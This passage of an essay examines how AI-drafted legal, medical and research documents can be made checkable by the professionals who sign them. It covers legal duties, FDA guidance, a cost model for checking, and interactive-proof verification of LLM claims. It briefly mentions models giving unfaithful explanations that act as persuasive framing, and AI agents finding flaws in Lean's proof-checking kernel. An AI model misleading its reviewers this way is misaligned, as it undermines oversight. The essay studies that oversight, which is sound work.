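# Designing AI outputs that the professional who signs them can check

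## What a signature commits a professional to

Lawyers, doctors, auditors and researchers now often start from a draft written by an AI system. The person who signs the finished document still answers for its errors to a court, a patient, a regulator or a journal. Working out how an assistant should present its claims, sources and doubts to that person involves law, medicine, psychology and machine learning. The problem is difficult mostly because a fluent draft takes minutes to produce but can take hours to check, and the signer rarely has that much time.

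Suppose an employment lawyer asks an AI assistant for a brief opposing summary judgment (the other side's request that the judge decide the case without a trial). Seven of the draft's twelve important claims are about the law, and each cites a court decision. The other five are about facts, and each cites a document in the case file. The lawyer has ninety minutes before the filing deadline, and the draft has three errors. Claim 5 states the law correctly but cites a decision about a different question. Claim 9 gives the date of the client's dismissal as March 14, matching a witness statement in the file, but the dismissal letter is dated March 4. The draft also omits a recent appeal decision that narrows the rule behind claim 2.

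The lawyer here is the *signer*, the named professional who takes responsibility for a document that an AI system helped to write. A *checkable output* is one whose errors a competent signer can find with a reasonable amount of time and effort. The *catch rate* is the share of errors in a draft that the signer finds and corrects before signing. If the lawyer corrects the date and the citation but never learns of the missing decision, the catch rate is two out of three. In ordinary practice nobody knows how many errors a draft contained, so researchers who want to measure a catch rate add mistakes to a draft on purpose, called *seeded errors*, and count how many the reviewers find.

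### Duties that come with the name

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the duty. An attorney of record must sign each filing for a client. Whoever presents it certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it serves no improper purpose, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing that law, and that its factual claims and denials have evidence to support them. The certification covers signing, filing and "later advocating" the paper, so a lawyer who discovers the true dismissal date a week after filing cannot repeat the false one at the hearing.

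A signer who sincerely believes a claim can still violate Rule 11 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure by skipping a check that a reasonable person would have made. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this objective standard of reasonable inquiry even to a client who signed.

The best explanation of why nobody else can do the checking is in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Attorney Ray LeFlore had signed papers alleging that the defendants forged his client's signature on documents granting film rights. The trial judge found that counsel had not investigated the allegation enough and imposed a $100,000 sanction, at first on LeFlore's firm. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a signing attorney cannot leave the judgment to a trusted subordinate or a partner,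 because the signature also represents that the attorney applied his own judgment. Scalia described the message to the lawyer as "not a 'team effort' but in the last analysis yours alone."

The Court concluded that judges could sanction only the individual who signed. A 1993 amendment changed that, and firms now normally share the liability, but the signer's own duty survived. If a lawyer cannot delegate the judgment to a licensed partner, delegating it to software is even harder to defend. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented on whether firms could be sanctioned, wrote that the signature also identifies one person who can answer the court's questions about the paper. A court can summon and discipline that person, but not a drafting assistant.

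Rule 11 also allows something close to a legal *hedge*, a word, number or mark used to signal that a claim may be wrong. A lawyer may file a factual claim that still lacks evidence if the filing has "specifically so identified" it and further investigation will likely support it. An assistant that separated the facts it found in the file from those it filled in would show the lawyer which claims to identify this way. The rule has no comparable clause for citing a court decision that may not exist.

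In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Amendments* (2026), changed the state's signature rule so that every signer represents that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited," effective June 15. This duty applies whether a person or an AI wrote the citation. When it made the change, the court also barred the state's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy. The day after the court acted, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, proposed the same sentence for the federal rule, hoping to prevent further standing orders from individual judges (Barksdale, 2026, *Rules Suggestion*).

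In Barksdale's version, the sentence would fall under Rule 11's opening words, so the lawyer would certify the citations to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Florida's clause has no such qualifier, which matters to a lawyer short of time. Read literally, it means that a lawyer who checked carefully but missed a false citation has made an untrue representation, although the court decides whether to sanction it. Neither text makes clear whether "accurately cited" covers claim 5, where the case exists and the reference is correct but the case does not support the point.

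The American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. It allows that a lawyer's good experience with a tool may justify less checking. A critique in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the opinion also describes these tools as "a rapidly moving target" and a vendor's update can change a tool's reliability from one week to the next. The objection is sound if the lawyer's experience is only with earlier versions of the product, but weaker if the firm has tested the current version on the same kind of task. Some reduction in checking is probably unavoidable anyway, because a lawyer who checks every claim as fully as possible saves little by using the tool.

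Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what signing means.

Medicine has no single counterpart to Rule 11. A doctor's duty comes from licensing rules, malpractice law and insurers' billing rules, and it covers acts as small as attesting a clinic note or replying to a patient's message. The next clinician relies on the signed note when prescribing. Unlike the lawyer with the brief, the doctor was at the visit and can check part of the note from memory, but memory does not help with what the assistant pulled from ten years of records.

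Researchers sign by accepting authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, expects each author to approve the final version and be accountable for the work. It says chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality. Co-authors may divide the labour, with a statistician answering for the models and a clinician for the diagnoses, as long as each can identify who is responsible for what. This is looser than Scalia's rule, but a person is still answerable for every part of the paper.

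### Truth, support and omission

A signer has to judge whether each claim is true, whether its source supports it, and whether the draft leaves out anything important. A draft that passes one of these checks fails another more often than one might expect.

*Citation support* means that the cited source exists and says what the output claims it says. Claim 5 states a rule that is good law, but it lacks citation support because the cited decision exists but concerns something else. Claim 9 is supported by the witness statement, which gives the date as March 14, but that date is wrong. If an assistant attached a working link to every claim, it would help the lawyer catch the error in claim 5 but might lead the lawyer to trust claim 9 more than they should.

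The missing appeal decision is harder to catch because the draft has no sentence about it to check. The lawyer could verify all twelve claims and still file a brief that misleads the court. Professional rules only partly address this problem. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if they know of it and the other side has not raised it. A lawyer who assumes the draft covers all the relevant authority may never learn of the decision.

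*Verification effort* is the time, skill and attention needed to establish whether a claim is right. Checking claim 9 might take one minute if the draft links to the dismissal letter, and half an hour if the lawyer has to look through an unsorted file. Checking claim 5 takes perhaps ten minutes of reading, plus the training to recognise what the decision was about; a new paralegal could spend the same ten minutes and see nothing wrong. Finding the omission takes a fresh search, and it is not obvious when to stop.

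*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If an assistant writes "80%" beside ten claims and eight of them are true, it is calibrated on that set. If only five are true, it is overconfident. With calibrated marks, a lawyer can expect about two errors among the ten claims but can't tell where they are, because every claim has the same mark. The marks help the lawyer choose which claims to check when they differ, say 99% on seven claims and 60% on three.

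*Overreliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong. A lawyer who files claim 5 as drafted has over-relied, whether from haste, ignorance or trust. *Automation bias* is narrower. It is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what it leaves out, despite other available evidence. If the lawyer's own notes give March 4 and the lawyer changes them to match the draft, that is an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the lawyer would normally search for recent appeal decisions but skips the search because nothing in the draft cast doubt on claim 2.

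More accurate systems do not automatically solve this problem. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka to argue that people trust highly accurate systems more and so are less likely to notice their failures. As drafts improve, the professional checking them may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors, though fewer errors may still reach the court overall because there are fewer to catch.

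### A legal test for reviewable software

US medical-device law comes closer than anything in Rule 11 to defining a checkable output. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude some software that advises clinicians. This matters to developers because device status can mean review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. To be excluded, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as lab results and clinical guidelines. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional. And its purpose must include enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

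The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the fourth condition. This final guidance, issued in January 2026, replaced a 2022 version. It is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the statute in some other way, but its recommendations are quite specific.

The developer should state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and on which patients. It should list the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality of data is needed. It should also explain in plain language whether the recommendation comes from a pooled analysis of trials, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning, and what data it is based on. It should report validation results so that a doctor can judge whether the people studied resemble the patient. Finally, the output should show what is known and unknown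 about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

In one of the FDA's worked examples, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies with the patient's diagnosis and demographics. In another, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way. The first passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a short note on the strength of each study, and the studies that most closely match the patient. The second fails because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the closest studies or the warnings on the drug labels. In these examples, whether the software passes depends on what the doctor can look up, not on how well it ranks treatments.

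Another example fails even though its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It recommends follow-up after a mammogram, but the doctor cannot see which parts of the record the algorithm considered, how the development and validation data differed, or which variables drove the recommendation. By contrast, a program that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their daily step counts passes, partly because it reports the days with missing data.

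In the 2026 version the agency also warned against information overload and recommended "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information," with further detail available as appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read this as a retreat from the agency's 2022 disclosure expectations, which they had thought virtually impossible to meet. They welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms but wonder whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Putting the most relevant information first helps the signer, because a fact on page 40 of a manual is of little use in a clinic. But the developer decides what is decision-relevant, so a doctor who reads only what comes first could miss something important that the developer didn't expect to matter.

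The FDA also loosened a related condition. In 2022 it had treated software that gave one answer, rather than a list of options, as a device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a client note from a law firm, a single recommendation can now escape regulation. The FDA itself says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Several of its examples are in effect drafts, including a proposed summary for a radiology report, to be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a professional. A single finished answer doesn't force the doctor to choose, as a list would, so any review depends on the doctor's own initiative.

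The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can stay outside active regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms and tools that decide whether to transfer a stroke patient are devices for the same reason. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when users cannot adequately consider other information. Urgent software is still allowed, but the regulator checks it instead of the clinician at the bedside.

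Cooley calls the FDA's appeal to automation bias controversial. Physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and the only source the FDA cites for its concern is a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. That is weak evidence for a claim about how doctors behave with current software. The rule on urgency doesn't depend on that claim, however. If reading the basis for a recommendation takes twenty minutes and the decision is due in five, even a doctor with no automation bias cannot complete the review.

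Rule 11 requires an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances," which include the time available, so a lawyer facing a deadline may owe a shorter check. When time is short, the FDA instead stops counting the human review as a safeguard.

If the assistant followed the FDA's list when drafting the brief, it would name the witness statement as the source for claim 9 and note that the dismissal letter gives a different date. For claim 2, it would list the databases it searched and the date its coverage ended, so the lawyer would at least know where to look for a later decision. Claim 5 would link directly to the passage it relies on.

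The test is limited as a definition of checkable because it covers what the developer intends and discloses but doesn't require evidence that clinicians catch errors. The agency says only that developers may in some cases need usability testing. The test also relies on the description of the logic being accurate. A language model can write its own account of how it reached an answer, but that account may not be a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what actually led the model there. An unfaithful account can work as *persuasive framing*, presentation that makes readers more likely to accept a claim without adding evidence for it. A doctor reading a fluent paragraph of reasoning can't easily tell which of the two it is.

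### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The nearest European provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, which the European Commission's *AI Act Explorer* lists among the requirements for high-risk systems. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider must also enable them to interpret an output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

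Article 14 is broader than the American test, since it is a duty and covers fields far from medicine. But it is vaguer about checking, because it requires only that the overseer be able to stay alert, while the FDA lists what a doctor must be able to see. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The criticism seems right for signers. A provider could plausibly meet the requirement with a warning and some training, without making it any easier for the lawyer with ninety minutes to get to the dismissal letter.

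None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal that July, postponed them. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. A general drafting assistant in a law office probably belongs to neither group.

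## Theory: when checking pays and what makes it cheap

No regulator yet prescribes what a general drafting assistant must show a lawyer, so the lawyer with ninety minutes has to decide which of the twelve claims to check. A simple cost model helps. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that checking it finds the error, *L* the loss if the lawyer signs the error, and *c* the *verification cost*, which is the time and effort of the check priced in money. Checking a claim pays when

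p × d × L > c

Suppose that a check finds nine errors in ten (d = 0.9), that a signed error costs $20,000 on average, and that an hour of the lawyer's time costs $200. If 2% of claims of this kind are wrong, checking one saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $360 on average. A fifteen-minute check costs $50, so the lawyer should do it. If a better AI model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the same check saves only $36 and no longer pays. A three-minute check would still pay, because it costs only $10.

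### What a better AI model changes

The lawyer in the table checks a claim if and only if checking lowers the expected cost per claim. That cost is the cost of the time spent checking plus the expected loss from errors that get through.

| Error rate | Time per check | Does the lawyer check? | Errors signed per 10,000 claims | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 minutes | Yes | 20 | $90 |
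| 2% | 3 minutes | Yes | 20 | $50 |
| 0.2% | 15 minutes | No | 20 | $40 |
| 0.2% | 3 minutes | Yes | 2 | $14 |

When a check takes fifteen minutes, switching to an AI model that makes a tenth as many errors leaves just as many in the signed documents, because checking is no longer worth the lawyer's time and the lawyer stops doing it. The lawyer is better off, but the courts and clients who read the documents benefit only if checking also becomes quick.

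Better models make short checks more important because, when errors are rare, the length of a check determines whether anyone checks at all. A fifteen-minute check costs more than it saves once fewer than about one claim in 360 is wrong, while a three-minute check remains worthwhile down to one in 1,800. At a 2% error rate, both are worthwhile, so the shorter check only saves time, worth $40 a claim. At 0.2%, the shorter check saves less, $26 a claim, but it is the only one worth doing.

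The loss *L* depends partly on institutions. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-drafted briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check cost more than doing it. If a signed error cost $100,000, the size of the sanction in *Pavelic*, the fifteen-minute check would be worth doing even at a 0.2% error rate. But the signer's own loss can be much smaller than the total. *AI Debt* (2026) points out that judges, clients and colleagues often bear the losses from AI drafts that nobody checked properly. A lawyer who counts only the firm's losses will therefore check too little.

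The lawyer also rarely knows *p*. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who must divide her time between checking quotations, judging whether an argument overstates its authority and testing the analysis, but has no evidence about where this tool tends to fail on this task. She must therefore either check everything or accept a risk she can't estimate.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

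The table assumes that *d* stays at 0.9 as errors become ten times rarer, but people may not sustain that. In visual search experiments, observers miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%.

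Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 positive and 50 negative mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers than when they viewed the same cancers in a set where half the cases were positive. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), so a radiologist's targets are about as rare as the errors in the better draft.

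If *d* fell to 0.7 in the example, a three-minute check would still pay, since it would cost $10 and save $28. But the lawyer would sign six errors per 10,000 claims instead of two.

The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn" and notes that it also appears in airport screeners and drivers. A law firm could imitate the bursts with practice drafts that contain many planted errors, though its lawyers might then waste time doubting good citations.

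However, the experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Comparing a date in a draft with the date on a letter beside it is also easy, so a good layout might reduce the effect. That is a guess, because the people in these studies searched images or watched roads rather than reading briefs.

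### What a good hedge is worth

Suppose the assistant marks two of the twelve claims as having a 15% risk of error and the other ten as having 0.5%, and that these figures are calibrated. The draft then contains 0.35 errors on average, 0.30 of them in the two flagged claims. If the lawyer checks only those two and finds 90% of their errors, the check catches 0.27 errors on average, about 77% of the total. If the flags are uninformative, checking two claims catches 15% of the errors on average.

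If a lawyer has time for only two checks, good flags avoid about $4,350 more in losses than no flags. In ninety minutes, at fifteen minutes per check, the lawyer can check six claims and catch 82% of expected errors with good flags, or 45% without them. Unflagged claims are worth checking too, because each check costs $50 and saves $90. The flags are therefore mainly useful for deciding what to check first.

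Three-minute checks do better than either. If the short check is as thorough as the long one, the lawyer could check all twelve claims in 36 minutes and catch 90% of the expected errors without flags. Flags would then help the lawyer choose which claims to give a full reading in the remaining 54 minutes. Neither flags nor shorter checks would reveal the missing appeal decision.

### Yuvaraj's paradox and a practitioner's reply

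In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. He defines net value as the efficiency gain from using AI minus the cost of manually verifying its output, and proposes that this cost rises as the efficiency gain does.

Yuvaraj gives two reasons why lawyers can't skip the checking. Generative models learn patterns in text and have no built-in connection to the facts, and they are too opaque for a lawyer to judge an answer by how the system reached it. A lawyer's duties to the court and client therefore require exhaustive verification. His plainer summary for the general public, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the paradox a hypothesis and adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients.

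Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an illustrative example in which an AI tool does ten hours' worth of research and returns 25 case citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports its point could take at least eight hours, or about 19 minutes a citation, so the lawyer would save at most two hours. If each citation took three minutes to check, the checking would take an hour and a quarter, and the lawyer would save most of the ten hours.

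So the paradox depends heavily on *c*. In the cost model, faster drafting does not make a citation slower to check. Yuvaraj could reply that faster drafting produces more claims to check, or that *L* rises as lawyers use AI for more important work. Both are plausible, but neither implies that checking will always increase enough to cancel the gain.

A legal practitioner makes a different case against the paradox in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. The critic argues that lawyers already verify junior associates' memos and expert reports, so AI only moves the work from writing to editing, and that many litigators already cite cases they haven't read. The critic also objects that Yuvaraj judges the technology by general chatbots that no careful lawyer would use for research, overestimates human accuracy, and ignores newer tools that retrieve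 real cases and validate citations.

The comparison with human drafts is the most useful of these points. If a junior's memo also needs three hours of checking, using AI doesn't add those hours. But a reader who replied to the critique pointed out that a junior who looks up cases in a law library finds cases that exist, while AI can invent one. Ruling out an invented case can take a long time, because the lawyer has to search until it seems safe to conclude that the case doesn't exist. The reader added that retrieval tools leave the lawyer to worry about what they omitted.

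Neither side has timed lawyers doing the work. The critic's point about newer tools is also weaker than it seems. Tools that retrieve real cases lower *p*, but if they leave *c* unchanged, they put the lawyer in the third row of the table, where nobody checks.

### Explanations that let the reader verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation helps someone decide whether to accept its answer only to the extent that it lets them verify that the answer is correct. Having the AI explain its answer is a popular way to help readers judge it, but showing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough to let them verify it.

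Their main example is an AI that says a maze has a route to the exit. To verify this without help, a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, in which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. In one illustration, the AI is right only 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 50% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and work out the rest themselves, which makes them right 55% of the time.

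Most explanations that researchers have tested instead highlight the words or list the factors that most influenced the AI. A highlight lets the reader check the answer only if the highlighted text establishes it. Highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Albert Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born. Highlighting "the special effects wowed me" in a film review looks the same on the screen, but it doesn't establish that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

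Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation enabled verification. In all five where it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, and five successes is a small number. Experiments that directly vary how much effort verification takes are a better test.

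The maze also shows the limits of a single piece of evidence. A route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. To check which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. The missing appeal decision raises the same difficulty. A quotation from an older case can show that the rule once existed, but to show that no later case narrowed it, the assistant would have to list the later cases.

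They also conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If an assistant found a case by matching keywords and then gave a legal rationale for citing it, the rationale would be unfaithful, but a lawyer could still check it against the case. That seems right for claims the lawyer can check against a source. It is less convincing for a judgment such as how a jury will react, where the lawyer has little to go on except the reasoning.

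Their paper also prefers to judge overreliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better, not by whether it turned out to be right. By that standard, a lawyer who skips a check that costs $50 and is worth $36 has acted reasonably, even if the claim later proves false. But the error still goes to court, so it makes sense to measure catch rates as well as judge the lawyer's strategy.

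### One paragraph written two ways

An invented paragraph from the employment lawyer's research memo shows how much the presentation could matter. An assistant might write:

> Ms. Ortiz has strong evidence of retaliation. A dismissal that closely follows a complaint supports an inference of causation, and an employer cannot rebut that inference with performance problems it never recorded. Ortiz complained to human resources in late February. The company dismissed her about two weeks later, on March 14, although her latest review rated her work satisfactory. See *Harlow v. Denby Freight*; *Pell v. Corran Foods*; Ortiz file.

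This reads well, but it contains five claims to check, and the lawyer gets only two case names and a folder. The same content could appear as separate claims, each with its evidence:

1. A dismissal soon after a complaint supports an inference of causation. *Harlow*, p. 7: "Discharge eleven days after the complaint permits an inference of causation."
2. An employer cannot rebut that inference with performance problems it never recorded. *Pell*, p. 12: "No written warning preceded the discharge, so the board rightly awarded unemployment benefits."
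3. Ortiz complained on February 27. Email, file p. 41: "I am reporting unpaid overtime on my team."
4. The company dismissed Ortiz on March 14. Witness statement, file p. 90: "Her last day was March 14." **Conflict:** dismissal letter, file p. 88: "Your employment ends today, March 4."
5. Her latest review was satisfactory. Review, file p. 63: "Overall rating: satisfactory."

The minutes below are assumptions. They include fifteen minutes to find and read each case, and half an hour to search an unsorted file for the dismissal date. That search is assumed to turn up the other two documents as well.

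| Claim | Fluent paragraph | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule on timing | 15 min | 3 min |
| 2. Rule on unrecorded problems | 15 min | 3 min |
| 3. Date of complaint | 5 min | 1 min |
| 4. Date of dismissal | 30 min | 2 min |
| 5. Latest review | 5 min | 1 min |
| **Total** | **70 min ($233)** | **10 min ($33)** |

The second version also makes the errors easier to see. The quotation from *Pell* is about unemployment benefits, so it doesn't support a rule about retaliation. The second version also shows the conflict in claim 4, whereas a lawyer working from the paragraph might find the witness statement first, see March 14 and stop checking.

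The shorter checks are probably less thorough, however. A quotation can be accurate and still mislead if the court rejected that argument on the next page. Suppose the three-minute check finds 60% of errors in a legal claim and the full reading finds 90%. At a 2% error rate, the extra twelve minutes cost $40 and save $120, so the lawyer should read the case. At 0.2%, they save only $12. If the assistant writes quotations from memory, they may be as unreliable as the claims, so software should copy them from the documents and link each one to its page.

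Neither version helps with the missing appeal decision. A sixth item could, if it listed the later decisions that cite *Harlow*.

### How many checks are enough

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes how many of the small claims in a document must pass before a signer can accept the whole. It draws on the interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. In the paper's model, the prover is a large language model (LLM) and the verifier is a person with limited time. Prover-verifier games use a similar arrangement to train AI models.

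Their example is a conference schedule that an LLM says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, then picks one at random and asks the LLM for the relevant entries. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a random check has a 1% chance of picking that one. The LLM can't hide the violation with a false answer, because the organiser compares its answer with fixed records.

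Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, *r* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly, and δ the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/(1 − r(1 − q)). The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

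If each check exposes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5) and the person performs it correctly 90% of the time (r = 0.9), each pass multiplies the score by about 1.8. Six passes take it beyond 20, the threshold for δ = 5%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the LLM does, even if it adapts its answers to the questions. They also prove that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chance that the LLM answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. In the six-round example, even with a perfect LLM, that guarantee is only 0.9⁶, or about 53%. More checks protect against false claims but give a true one more chances to fail. A review therefore has a shortest and a longest useful length, and if the person is unreliable enough, no length meets both targets.

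Several small checks can be more reliable than one big one. In a worked example by Zhang and colleagues, a person has to verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying them again would be an exact check, but the researchers assume that the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% target. Five quick randomised tests with the same total effort bring that limit down to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. This advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is assumed to be. If its assumed mental load is halved, it also meets the targets for both rejecting wrong products and accepting correct ones.

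The schedule is the closer analogy for legal drafts, and its organiser needs more than 300 passed checks with 100 requirements, r = 0.9 and δ = 5%. By the same formula, a brief with one bad citation among twelve needs 39 random checks. Checking all twelve citations twice takes 24 checks, and would miss the bad one only about 1% of the time if the second reading were independent of the first. Random checks work well when one error shows up almost everywhere, as in the matrix test, but a wrong date usually appears in one sentence, so the lawyer is better off giving every claim a quick check.

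The theory also depends on conditions that a law office rarely meets. The claim must be definitely true or false, and someone must know how likely each check is to expose a false claim. The person must be reliable however the LLM presents its answers, even when the presentation makes checking harder, so an average success rate from a trial wouldn't be enough.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the model on people, but they simulated dialogues in which a second LLM played the verifier, without the formal checks or the scoring rule. On one set of difficult science questions, a small LLM accepted 15% of wrong initial answers unchanged and 67% of right ones. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of wrong ones and 25% of right ones. Asking questions apparently didn't help much when the verifier knew too little to judge the answers.

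### When a computer does the checking

Mathematics now has an extreme example of output that is easy to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for a person to read, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

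The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. It applies four tests: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and whether every step of the proof is valid. Computers checked the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had examined the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

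That definition is short: if the function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives it in two lines of Lean, though a reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the function. The proof fills 175,187 files, and the fastest independent checking program took three minutes and 15 seconds to check it on a large computer.

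The checking programs can also have faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including one formally proved consistent, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that runs that checker could still cause errors, so they also wrote a version in another programming language. Several independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof, and it would be very surprising if they all shared a fault.

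People still have a lot to do before they understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page draft explanation that still rests on thirteen unproved assumptions and takes some inputs from the Lean code. Anthropic staff have since cut the formal proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed the checks. Mathematicians can be sure the theorem is true before they can explain why, which reflects Fok and Weld's distinction between verifying an answer and following the reasoning behind it.

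People mainly still have to check what the statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. A mistake in the other direction could produce a statement that is provable but much weaker than the one people wanted.

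A similar problem arises when the formal code covers only part of a paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file states only a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the code had passed might make the same mistake as a lawyer who saw that *Pell* exists but didn't notice that it concerns unemployment benefits, not retaliation.

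Sometimes even the statement of a theorem is long. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of the algebraic objects called finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. When Xena's post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

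## Records of signed documents and drafts in use

Legal briefs, consultants' reports and clinic notes have no proof checker, so their errors come to light only when somebody notices them. Most of the evidence about AI-assisted documents in practice comes from court decisions and news reports about errors that the signer missed, and from hospital software that logs what clinicians do with its drafts.

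### Court filings with false citations

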